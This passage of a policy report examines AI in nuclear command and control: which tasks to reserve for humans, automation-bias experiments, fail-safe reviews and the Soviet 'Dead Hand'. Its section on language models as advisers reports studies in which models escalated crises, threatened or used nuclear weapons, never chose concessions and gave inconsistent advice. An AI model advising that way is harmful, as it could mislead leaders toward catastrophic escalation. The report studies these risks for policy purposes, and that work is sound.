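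### Drawing the line, task by task

A state could not reserve detection for humans, but it could promise that officers will always be able to see the unprocessed signal. It could make a similar promise about combining data from different sources. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for linking all its forces, in which AI would help commanders "make sense" of incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into the same scheme. A state could declare that officers will still see each sensor's findings separately, which is easier to define than a ban on combining data.

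Whoever writes the list of strike options can strongly influence the choice. Scientific American describes surveys by the psychologist Paul Slovic and a colleague about a nuclear strike on Iran. When respondents could choose between no strike, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, more of them chose the smaller strike than in an earlier version of the question. The largest strike may have made the smaller one look moderate. Presidents may respond differently from survey respondents, but they would also choose from a short list, and under pressure. A declaration that people write every option would be hard to enforce, because a planner could make minor edits to an AI draft and claim to have written it.

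In targeting, machines help most with targets that move. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using the Maven targeting software needed twenty people to match a cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep control over selecting and attacking targets, according to Su and colleagues. A nuclear-armed state could borrow that standard and promise that an officer will approve each target. But an officer with an hour to approve 300 launchers found by software would have twelve seconds for each. A rival would probably also worry more that software could find its launchers than about who approved the list.

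The later steps are simpler. For execution, Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, reported a clear rule. The US Air Force would arm its B-21 bomber, which may be able to fly without a crew, with nuclear weapons only when people were flying it. For transmission, a state could let machines choose the order's route but require a person to release it. For authentication, it could let a machine check the code but require an officer to speak to the leader, although Shanahan warns that an adversary could fake a leader's voice or image.

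Recalling a launch order is an exception to the usual worry about machines. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Su and colleagues, keeps a human in the loop for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Read strictly, this would rule out software that blocks a launch after finding a fault in the order. A rival has little reason to fear a machine that can only stop a launch, but the state that owns it has more, since an enemy might trigger it. A declaration could forbid machines to advance a launch order without restricting their use to stop one.

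### How much to reserve

The most modest position reserves only the launch decision for humans. Kahn proposed that the nuclear powers agree to require final human confirmation for any launch, and argued that they would give up nothing because they already work this way. Such a promise is also short enough for adversaries to agree on. Even in Russia, which opposes joint commitments on the subject, the commander of the missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, he explained that his forces had not yet fully studied the AI they were introducing even for routine tasks. That objection could disappear as the technology improves, but a formal declaration would still bind Russia.

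The weakness of this position is that a promise everyone already keeps does nothing about the software most likely to mislead a leader. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. In closed meetings with Su and colleagues' institute, or in similar settings, they said that stressing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

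A stricter position also reserves for humans the judgement that an attack is under way. Kahn wanted people involved in early warning as well as in launching. Chatham House notes that human judgement has prevented the use of nuclear weapons several times, often because somebody acted against protocol. But that record excludes cases in which people overruled a machine that was right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the finding under extreme stress.

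A state could require officers and software to agree before anyone reported an attack to the leader. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the state more likely to miss a real attack. A state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack might accept that risk, while one that relied on launch on warning might not.

The strictest position is that a person must independently check anything AI tells the leader. The main reason comes from Shanahan (2026), who suggested in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that AI's influence on what commanders believe may be more dangerous than giving it authority over weapons. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) similarly feared that a human in the loop would not be enough if technology made the information unreliable, and their concern led to NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications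 of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The 32 experts interviewed for that study also saw an opportunity for technology to increase confidence in warnings, and a rule that kept AI away from warning data would give up that opportunity.

Shanahan's minimum is that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes less work than checking, but a leader who learns that AI helped to write a report still does not know whether the report is right. Checking everything is probably impossible in a crisis, since an intelligence summary may draw on hundreds of documents that analysts sorted with AI months before. A narrower, practical rule would require at least one judgement that reaches the leader to come from officers who have examined the sensor data and have not seen the AI's conclusion. This rule is the most worth declaring because a state could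 write it into a procedure and practise it.

### Pre-delegation and the choice of human

Declaring a task human-only leaves open which human performs it. Under pre-delegation, leaders authorise officers in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain conditions, for instance if an attack has killed the leaders or cut their links to the forces. A state that has done this can truthfully declare that only people authorise nuclear use, even if that person is a submarine captain. Kahn describes the Soviet "Dead Hand" as a way of passing authority to junior officers, who still had to decide.

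Pre-delegating launch authority makes killing the leader less useful to an enemy. It can also help a leader wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that somebody else could still respond. But it allows more people to start a nuclear war, probably with worse information. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, most scholars of the subject think that vulnerable command links make a first strike more tempting and escalation harder to control. Pre-delegation reduces the temptation to strike first but may make escalation even harder to control.

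Software could also take over judging whether the conditions for a launch are met. Suppose officers may launch if they have lost contact with the capital and an attack is under way, and a program reports that both are true. The officers would still authorise the launch, but their only real decision would be whether to believe the program.

Concentrating authority also has risks. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warns that predictable biases can distort a leader's judgement, and quotes President Trump's answer when asked what could restrain him on the world stage: "My own morality. My own mind." NTI's *Risky Business* presents the case for requiring a president to consult the cabinet and military advisers whenever there is time. Chatham House notes that the duty officers who read the data can also escalate or calm a crisis through what they report to their superiors.

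Naming a single leader in a declaration would be clear, but an enemy would then know whose death would prevent retaliation. States will therefore want to keep the order of succession secret. They could still declare the lowest rank that may ever authorise nuclear use, and promise that authority will never pass to an officer solely on the basis of a machine's report.

### Whether the person exercises judgement

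Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

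In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for factors such as age, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

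Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to defer to anyone. The civilians also took the test three years earlier than the cadets.

Another of the study's results is less reliable. Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was correct only about half the time, they would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

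Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a series of images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at the place it showed. A humanlike robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58% of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72% overall to 54%. They deferred this often even though the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs.

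The evidence available to participants probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The cadets could still check the aircraft's features, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory and never learned whether they had been right. Those who gave in to the robot had also been less confident to begin with. An officer at a radar console is in a position more like the cadets', while a president listening to a summary more closely resembles the participants with the robot. This is a good reason to reserve attack assessment for officers who can see the data, and not to rely on the leader to catch a mistake.

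Neither experiment closely reproduced the conditions of a nuclear command post. Nuclear officers are older than cadets, train for years and work in teams with procedures for resolving doubts. But their warning software might be right every day for ten years before its first serious error, a situation neither study reproduced. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadet study also could not test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, which is one of the two kinds of error an early-warning system can make.

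The closest imitation of a president's position is a virtual-reality crisis designed by the researchers Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt. They tested students and Washington policy professionals in it in late 2021, according to Princeton SGS, a science and security programme at Princeton University. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, the journalist Borger (2021) describes playing the president, with incomplete information and less than 15 minutes to decide. The mildest option would have killed at least five million people, and Borger found it hard to take in the details while people shouted through an earpiece and from the screens. According to Princeton SGS, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally. However, the participants knew that nobody would die, and a real president would probably be under even more stress.

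### Language models as advisers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, but the result is worrying for any AI adviser that would work under time pressure.

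Payne's results on all-out war are weaker. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that such accidents happened in 86% of the games and produced two of the three all-out wars. Payne also reports that accidents caused those two wars, and notes that GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions before the accidents made them worse.

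*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and simpler test. It put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the crisis questions, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an aide who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice.

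The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study of foreign-policy choices in which models were most aggressive in roles that included the United States. The two studies tested different models and kinds of decision, so a government could not safely assume a model cautious on one subject would be cautious on another.

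These results are only indirect evidence about nuclear officers, because no officer read the advice or decided whether to follow it. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and some of the differences between countries may reflect real doctrine. Payne cites an earlier American–Chinese war game in which models were significantly more aggressive than human experts. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are dated. The models' inconsistency is still a reason to let only humans generate options, or at least to require planners to run a model many times and show the leader how much its answers varied.

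### Six minutes and a 97% rating

Suppose a state has declared that only its president may authorise nuclear use. Its satellites detect what appear to be missiles, and the president has six minutes to respond. An AI-written summary gives a 97% probability of an attack. Connecting the call and hearing the summary takes two minutes, and going through the options and reading out the code will take three. That leaves one minute to decide whether the attack is real, possibly before ground radar has detected anything.

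The meaning of the 97% depends on how engineers built the program. If they trained it on simulated cases, half of which were attacks, the rating means that the evidence is about 32 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm (0.97 divided by 0.03). Suppose that, before seeing this evidence, advisers would have put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000. The odds then become

(1/999) × (0.97/0.03) ≈ 0.032

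which is a probability of about 3%. In a severe crisis, with a starting chance of one in ten, the same evidence would give 78%. But if the engineers had already built the political situation into the rating, a president who adjusted it again would count the same information twice. The number on the screen looks identical in each case, and somebody would have to explain the difference in that one minute.

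If the president orders a launch, the state has kept its promise that a person would authorise it, even if nobody examined the infrared data or questioned the rating. If the state had also reserved attack assessment for humans, the warning officers would have had to study the signals and reach their own conclusion, rather than simply read out the 97%, for it to keep its promise. Under the narrower rule on independent checks, the president would have heard a second judgement from officers who had not seen the rating. If those officers disagreed with the software, the president would at least know there was reason to doubt it.

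The people doing the check might also need more than six minutes. The state would then have to break its declaration or let the deadline pass and risk losing missiles in their silos. A government that intended to keep its declaration would need forces that could survive the wait. A rival could learn something about its sincerity by asking how many minutes its procedures allow for the check and what happens when that time runs out.

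## National fail-safe reviews and sharing their findings

In a fail-safe review, a state comprehensively examines its own nuclear systems for ways that someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. A government that has promised that officers will check every warning for themselves can use such a review to find out whether they do.

### What reviewers examine

According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the safeguards under review include coded locks, switches that physically prevent a detonation when other safety steps fail, and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon. Reviewers also look for weaknesses in supply chains, staff vetting, laboratory practice, command procedures and communications.

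At a workshop in New Delhi, American participants explained how a fail-safe review differs from the Pentagon's other reviews. The Nuclear Posture Review sets strategy. Routine security reviews check the forces regularly, but the people who run those forces may be too busy with daily problems to notice deeper ones. A fail-safe review brings in experts and former officials to look at the whole system afresh (NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025)).

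Supporters disagree about what a review should cover. The Americans in New Delhi described the review as independent of doctrine, while participants at an earlier workshop in Beijing discussed no-first-use policies as a possible fail-safe step. A review that leaves out doctrine is probably easier to carry out, because generals can accept a search for faults without reopening the argument over when to use nuclear weapons.

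Reviewers need access to every organisation involved, since many faults arise where one organisation's work meets another's. For example, the engineers who build a missile classifier may assume officers will compare its output with radar data, while the officers assume the engineers have already done so. In NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), American participants proposed that nobody who currently runs part of the nuclear forces should sit on the review team, and that staff who report a weakness should know they will not be punished and that the information will stay secret.

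A state can review its own systems without anyone else's consent, so the review requires no negotiation or treaty verification. A rival also cannot stop the review by walking out, as China did from the nuclear talks in 2024.

### The two American reviews

Senator Sam Nunn, who had helped propose the risk reduction centres, pressed for the first American review, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered it. Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired the committee, which worked from 1990 to 1992 with three working groups and five study groups. The committee heard briefings from outside experts, used teams that played the adversary, and considered dissenting views.

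According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), Cheney asked the committee whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and reliably carry out a genuine order. The committee also had to consider coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and devices that could destroy a weapon after a mistaken launch.

The locks are the committee's best-documented result. The Pentagon's 1994 posture review and its 1995 statement to Congress both include plans for them, and the Pentagon finished adding them to ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. NTI also found a public statement suggesting that the Pentagon had clarified its procedures for launch messages, but it found little about what happened to the destruct devices.

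Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the committee with more than 50 steps, a figure outsiders cannot check. He worked on defence policy at the White House from 1993 to 2001, so he may know of changes that remain classified.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, which became law in December 2021, Congress required a second independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, conducted in a similar way to the first. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the Pentagon described the review's scope as nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing.

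The findings remain secret. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), a summary of a later workshop, states that the review examined "the threats posed by AI". This is the most specific public statement about AI, and it could mean hackers using AI against American command links or faults in AI that the United States had installed. A rival would particularly want to know about the installed AI, but the statement does not make clear whether the reviewers looked at any.

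The Biden administration chose not to release even a redacted version of its review, although its predecessors had released a redacted version of the 1992 report. It reasoned that publication might make other governments feel obliged to publish their own results, and so less willing to conduct reviews. This is plausible, but the earlier release seems to have had the opposite effect. Participants in New Delhi called the redacted 1992 report a useful starting point for a state that wanted to learn how to conduct a review.

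### Workshops with five nuclear-armed states

Nunn, by then co-chair of NTI, proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct a review. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), describes the campaign that followed. From May 2024, NTI supported APLN and the European Leadership Network, two networks of former officials and experts, which held workshops with participants from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. The workshops have not included Russia, Israel or North Korea. In February 2026, 75 senior figures from around the world called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards.

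The Chinese participants were among the most receptive. At the first Beijing meeting, in October 2024, current and former Chinese officials and experts agreed with their visitors that reviews would be valuable. They accepted that retired scientists and officers could conduct them, but without foreign inspection (NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025)). They also had trouble translating "fail-safe". One possible translation meant preventing the loss of control over nuclear weapons, and another meant managing the consequences of an accident. A government that adopted the second could conduct a thorough review without examining its warning software.

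A second Beijing meeting in October 2025 produced plans for a joint statement by China and the United States, or by the P5, ideally before the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) suggests a text as simple as the P5's 2022 sentence that a nuclear war must never be fought. Such a statement would be easy to sign but reveal little unless it committed each government to a date or scope for its fail-safe review.

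British officials opposed an independent review on the American model. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records their argument that Britain has only one nuclear weapon system and already reviews it continuously. Retired Rear Admiral John Gower has written that he was responsible for an annual report on the system's vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2014. The unit that did the work reported to him, but he was confident that it was independent of policy. The officials were cautiously interested in greater openness, though ministers currently cannot discuss the review mechanism even with Parliament.

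French officials also saw no immediate need for an outside review. They rely on the *contrôle gouvernemental*, a set of legal rules for controlling nuclear weapons. The police unit that carries out some of the checks does not answer to the chief of staff, and staff report minor irregularities before they can cause an incident. The officials wanted other states to be more transparent and thought more openness with the French public could be useful. But participants agreed that transparency could sometimes weaken deterrence (NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025)).

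Indian participants generally saw value in independent reviews but argued that their country's no-first-use policy, low alert status and separate storage of warheads and missiles already reduce the risk. They also said that the nature and frequency of reviews should depend partly on how far disruptive technologies have spread and matured in South Asia and how much conventional and nuclear systems overlap there, since both differ from the American case.

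Pakistani participants saw a tension between keeping a review secret, admitting vulnerabilities and being transparent. They asked how a state could prove that it had completed a review if the results were entirely classified, and feared that another state might exploit any weakness that was disclosed. They believed that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe commitments credible. The Americans replied that each government could decide for itself what to disclose, including whether it had held a review at all. This discretion makes reviews easier to accept but does not solve the problem of credibility.

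The participants and organisers agreed on these summaries, but NTI campaigns for reviews and helped persuade Congress to require one. The summaries are therefore most convincing where they record resistance, and less informative where they praise the host country. The London and Paris summaries both conclude that the host country appears to have "a very good story to tell", although neither government had shown the visitors its classified findings. No summary records a commitment by any of the five governments to conduct an independent review.

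### Reviews designed for AI

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of reviews that account for AI. She argued that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before relying on it.

The first assumption was already doubtful, because NORAD's computers did not behave as designed in 1979 or 1980, even though they contained nothing that learned from data. Williams is more persuasive about testing. An engineer can check a coded lock by confirming that wrong codes don't open it, but nobody can list all the infrared images that a classifier might receive, so a program that passes a million tests may still fail on an unusual combination of sunlight and cloud.

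Reviewers could test how the whole system handles a wrong answer from the classifier. In an exercise on an isolated copy of the network, they could insert a false track that the classifier rates as a missile, give officers the usual time to respond, and count how many reject it. They could then remove a real track and see whether anyone notices. These tests would show whether the classifier's mistakes are likely to reach a leader, but they would not prove the classifier safe.

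The team would also need different members. Williams observes that advanced AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Retired admirals and weapons scientists might not know which questions to ask about training data. Engineers from AI companies would know, but their employers might be selling software to the armed forces under review.

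A review's scope can also be too narrow. Williams, like Shanahan, is concerned about AI in intelligence work outside the command system. Read narrowly, the Pentagon's description of the 2022 review covers weapons, command and warning systems but not the intelligence software that supports them. A review with the same limits could find every warning system sound but miss the risk of a misleading AI-written assessment reaching the president.

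The two American reviews were also thirty years apart. Participants in the 2026 Pakistan workshop suggested "modular" reviews, which would examine one technology or update one part of an earlier review, and thought the AI part of the American review might already need updating. Britain's continuous review and France's regularly updated rules may suit software better than a large study once in a generation. France revised its rules in February 2024 because of growing weaknesses in critical computer systems. But the staff of a permanent unit can grow used to the problems they see every day, which is the reason for bringing in outsiders.

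### Four levels of sharing

A state that has completed a review could disclose only that it took place, or it could also describe its method, its general lessons or the specific faults it found. The examples in this table concern an imaginary missile classifier.

| What a state shares | Example | What a rival learns | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Outside experts finished a review this year | That the government looked for faults, but not what it found | Almost nothing |
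| Method | Reviewers inserted false tracks and watched how officers responded | Whether the review covered AI and could have found serious faults | Which systems officials worry about |
| General lessons | Classifiers can be overconfident about unfamiliar clouds | A kind of fault to look for in its own software | The broad area of a weakness |
| Specific faults | This classifier mistakes low sunlight on high cloud for a missile | One definite danger, and perhaps how the state will repair it | How to cause a false alarm until engineers fix the fault |

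The United States has disclosed that its second review took place and broadly what it covered, but little else. It released more about the first review, including the committee's charter, the topics the committee studied and some of its recommendations.

The United States has also published general lessons from a different kind of review. In 2014, after a series of incidents involving the nuclear forces and their leaders, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an external review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Hagel Announces Nuclear Force Reforms* reports that the forces were meeting their current demands but had "systemic problems" that could undermine their safety and effectiveness in future. A public summary from the department listed inadequate computer systems for civilian staff and an ageing workforce in naval shipyards, among other faults. The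 summary showed foreign governments that the Pentagon was willing to criticise itself, without identifying specific computers they could attack.

Even disclosing a review's method can reveal more than officials intend. If a government announced that its reviewers had spent six months on one satellite ground station, foreign intelligence services would try to find out why. Report titles can also be revealing. The GAO, Congress's audit office, classifies some of its reports on nuclear forces but leaves some of their titles unclassified. APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* includes a list of these unclassified titles, which Frank O'Donnell compiled because they indicate real problems in the American force.

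Sharing general lessons offers the best balance for AI because a rival's engineers can test those lessons on their own software. Governments could also limit these exchanges to states that have completed their own reviews, so that each side would have something to offer and to lose.

### Help with weapon locks and safety

States have shared knowledge about nuclear safety before. Su and colleagues cite past cooperation on permissive action links as a model for work on AI. The Kirkpatrick committee recommended transferring selected safety, security and control technologies to others case by case. It listed an overview of both countries' command structures and a shared lexicon of command terms as possible steps with Russia. French officials told the Paris workshop that their own safeguards had inspired the first American review.

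States can share help with weapon locks more easily than the findings of a fail-safe review. An engineer can explain how a lock works without revealing the code, and the other state can build and test its own. Neither side has to admit that its weapons are unsafe. The closest equivalent for AI would be a test method, or a screen design that shows officers each sensor's readings separately. The recipient might still suspect a trick, especially if it received finished software instead of an explanation.

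Britain has accepted much deeper scrutiny. Its officials said in London that the United States independently reviews British fail-safe arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement. This shows that a nuclear-armed state can let another examine its safeguards for decades. But the two countries are close allies, and Britain has little reason to fear that the United States will use the findings to plan an attack.

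### Secret reviews and admitted faults

A secret review can make other countries safer, but, as the Pakistani question about proof suggests, it doesn't reassure them. If American reviewers find and fix a fault that might have caused a false alarm, people in Moscow and Beijing benefit even if they never hear of it. But if their governments don't know about the repair, they will keep planning for the fault they suspect.

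Outsiders can see some evidence of a review without seeing its findings. A public law required the American review, and legislators from both parties can complain if the Pentagon ignores the results. Changes to hardware may also appear in budgets and official statements, as the submarine locks did. A government with no independent legislature or public defence budget would have fewer ways to show that its review was real. It could name the reviewers and let them answer foreign experts' questions about method, though it would still decide what they could say.

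A more serious limitation is that reviewers look for accidents and unauthorised acts, not for bad intentions. A state with a secret automated retaliation system could review it rigorously to ensure it fired only under the conditions its leaders had chosen, then truthfully announce that independent experts had found its safeguards sound. Rivals would have some reason to worry less about a mistaken launch, but they would learn nothing about the automated system itself.

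The opposite objection is that admitting faults invites attack. The risk depends on who could exploit the fault. When the Pentagon announced plans to put coded locks on its submarines, it revealed that the weapons there lacked them, but an enemy could do little with that information because the locks guard mainly against the submarine's own crew. Disclosing that a classifier mistakes sunlight for a missile is riskier, because an enemy might learn to imitate the sunlight or hide a real launch behind it.

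A state could repair a fault before disclosing it, which works well for a lock or a faulty chip. With a learned model, engineers may be unsure that retraining has removed the fault, and an enemy could try to exploit it in the new version. The state would do better to keep the details secret, share the general lesson, and disclose that officers now compare the classifier's output with a second sensor.

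Waiting also leaves other countries exposed to the same fault. Suppose two rivals have each adapted the same commercial model to sort satellite images, and reviewers in one country discover what makes it misclassify them. They have probably found a weakness in the other country's warning system too. Their government could warn the rival and reduce the risk of a false alarm, or keep the weakness secret to exploit in a war. The United States reportedly kept the Soviet weaknesses behind CANOPY WING secret so that it could exploit them in a war. A rival that knows this history may doubt that it would receive a warning.

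## Secrecy or disclosure about automated retaliation

Late in the Cold War, Soviet planners feared that an American attack might kill their leaders or cut the links to their missiles before anyone could order a response. They built a back-up launch system called Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, and kept it as secret as the United States kept CANOPY WING. Perimeter is the best-known example of an automated retaliation system, which would release or transmit a retaliatory order with little or no human action once certain conditions were met. Witnesses disagree about how much human action Perimeter required.

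### What witnesses say about Perimeter

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet launch procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. In peacetime, Soviet missile units were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the top leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.

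The preliminary command also gave at least one reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch. Its operators had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost both the national leadership and the General Staff's central command post. They could then use Perimeter, which is only a communication system. Its missiles carry radio transmitters that send the launch order to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Podvig says it is unknown how much discretion the operators had.

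In interviews with a Pentagon contractor in the early 1990s, published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), former Soviet officials disagreed about whether sensors could fire the command missiles. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the military had considered this but found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department, said that the sensors were part of the system and that, once leaders had released a safeguard, a flash, a shock wave or radiation would set off the missiles. General Varfolomei Korobushin, formerly of the missile forces' staff, agreed that nobody would need to push a button. However, Kataev took part in Korobushin's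 interview, so their accounts are not fully independent.

A 1985 document supports Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed what was apparently Kataev's own department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would have activated in a crisis, had not received enough attention. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published the document and concluded that the Soviet Union never built the system. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained of neglect if the system had already been in service, although the document cannot rule out that it entered service later.

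Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the missile forces who visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s, is the best-known witness to the system's human crew. According to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers in the bunkers might have had to decide whether to retaliate.

| Claim | Support | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Command missiles could send a launch order to the silos | Podvig, Danilevich, Kataev and Korobushin | None of substance |
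| Leaders had to activate the system in a crisis | Podvig, Kataev and Korobushin | Nobody has published the exact procedure |
| Duty officers made the last decision | Mainly Yarynich | Their orders are unknown |
| Sensors could launch the missiles without a crew | Kataev and Korobushin | Danilevich's denial and the 1985 document |
| Three officers were on duty, from 1985 | An essay by Beudot, *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* | Other accounts give different dates and no exact number |

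Yarynich said it was "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret. Podvig observes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, but does not say why. Soviet leaders may have kept quiet partly out of habit and partly for fear that the Americans would attack the bunkers or jam the radios. They might also have expected disbelief, since their 1982 no-first-use pledge had met with considerable scepticism abroad.

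### Medvedev's threat and the American submarines

Russian commanders have since confirmed that the system still exists. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, who led the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was "on combat duty", according to The Blaze's *Unintended consequences*. A former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", as Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* recounts. The improvement could mean better radios or a smaller role for the crew, a difference that would matter a great deal to a rival.

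Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, taunted President Trump with the system in the summer of 2025. Trump had given Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine, and when Medvedev criticised the ultimatum, Trump told him to "watch his words". Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the "non-existent in nature 'Dead Hand'" could be. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words (Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025)).

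Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, and the US Navy declined to comment, RFE/RL reported. Three days later the Kremlin played down the move and urged restraint (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). Its spokesman added that President Putin's position was the definitive one (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025).

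Medvedev had invoked the system and denied its existence in the same phrase, so American officials learned nothing about who or what would decide to launch. Trump's reply was just as vague, but Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, a comment for a Finnish research institute, considers it useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion. Medvedev's remark gives little reason to hint at such a system, because Trump answered it with a military order rather than a concession.

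### The argument for disclosure

An enemy might attack a country's leaders hoping that nobody could then order retaliation. A back-up system removes that hope only if the enemy knows about it. Belyakov's 1985 document proposed activating the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig compares this to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine fails to deter because its owners have kept it secret.

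Some evidence suggests that knowledge of Perimeter influenced American policy. Lowther and McGiffin write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that after the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. They do not say when this happened or how they know that Perimeter was the reason.

Like pre-delegation, a back-up system could let a leader wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching on it. Under the Soviet procedure, leaders could respond to an ambiguous alarm by sending the preliminary command, which committed them to nothing. Podvig thinks this would have made them fairly willing to send it.

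Soviet leaders did not need to tell Washington about Perimeter to gain this benefit, since their own confidence in the system was enough. But disclosure could have reassured the Americans that Moscow was less likely to launch in response to a false alarm. It could also have warned them that cutting Soviet command links in a conventional war, even for ordinary military reasons, might meet one of the conditions for a launch.

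### The argument for ambiguity

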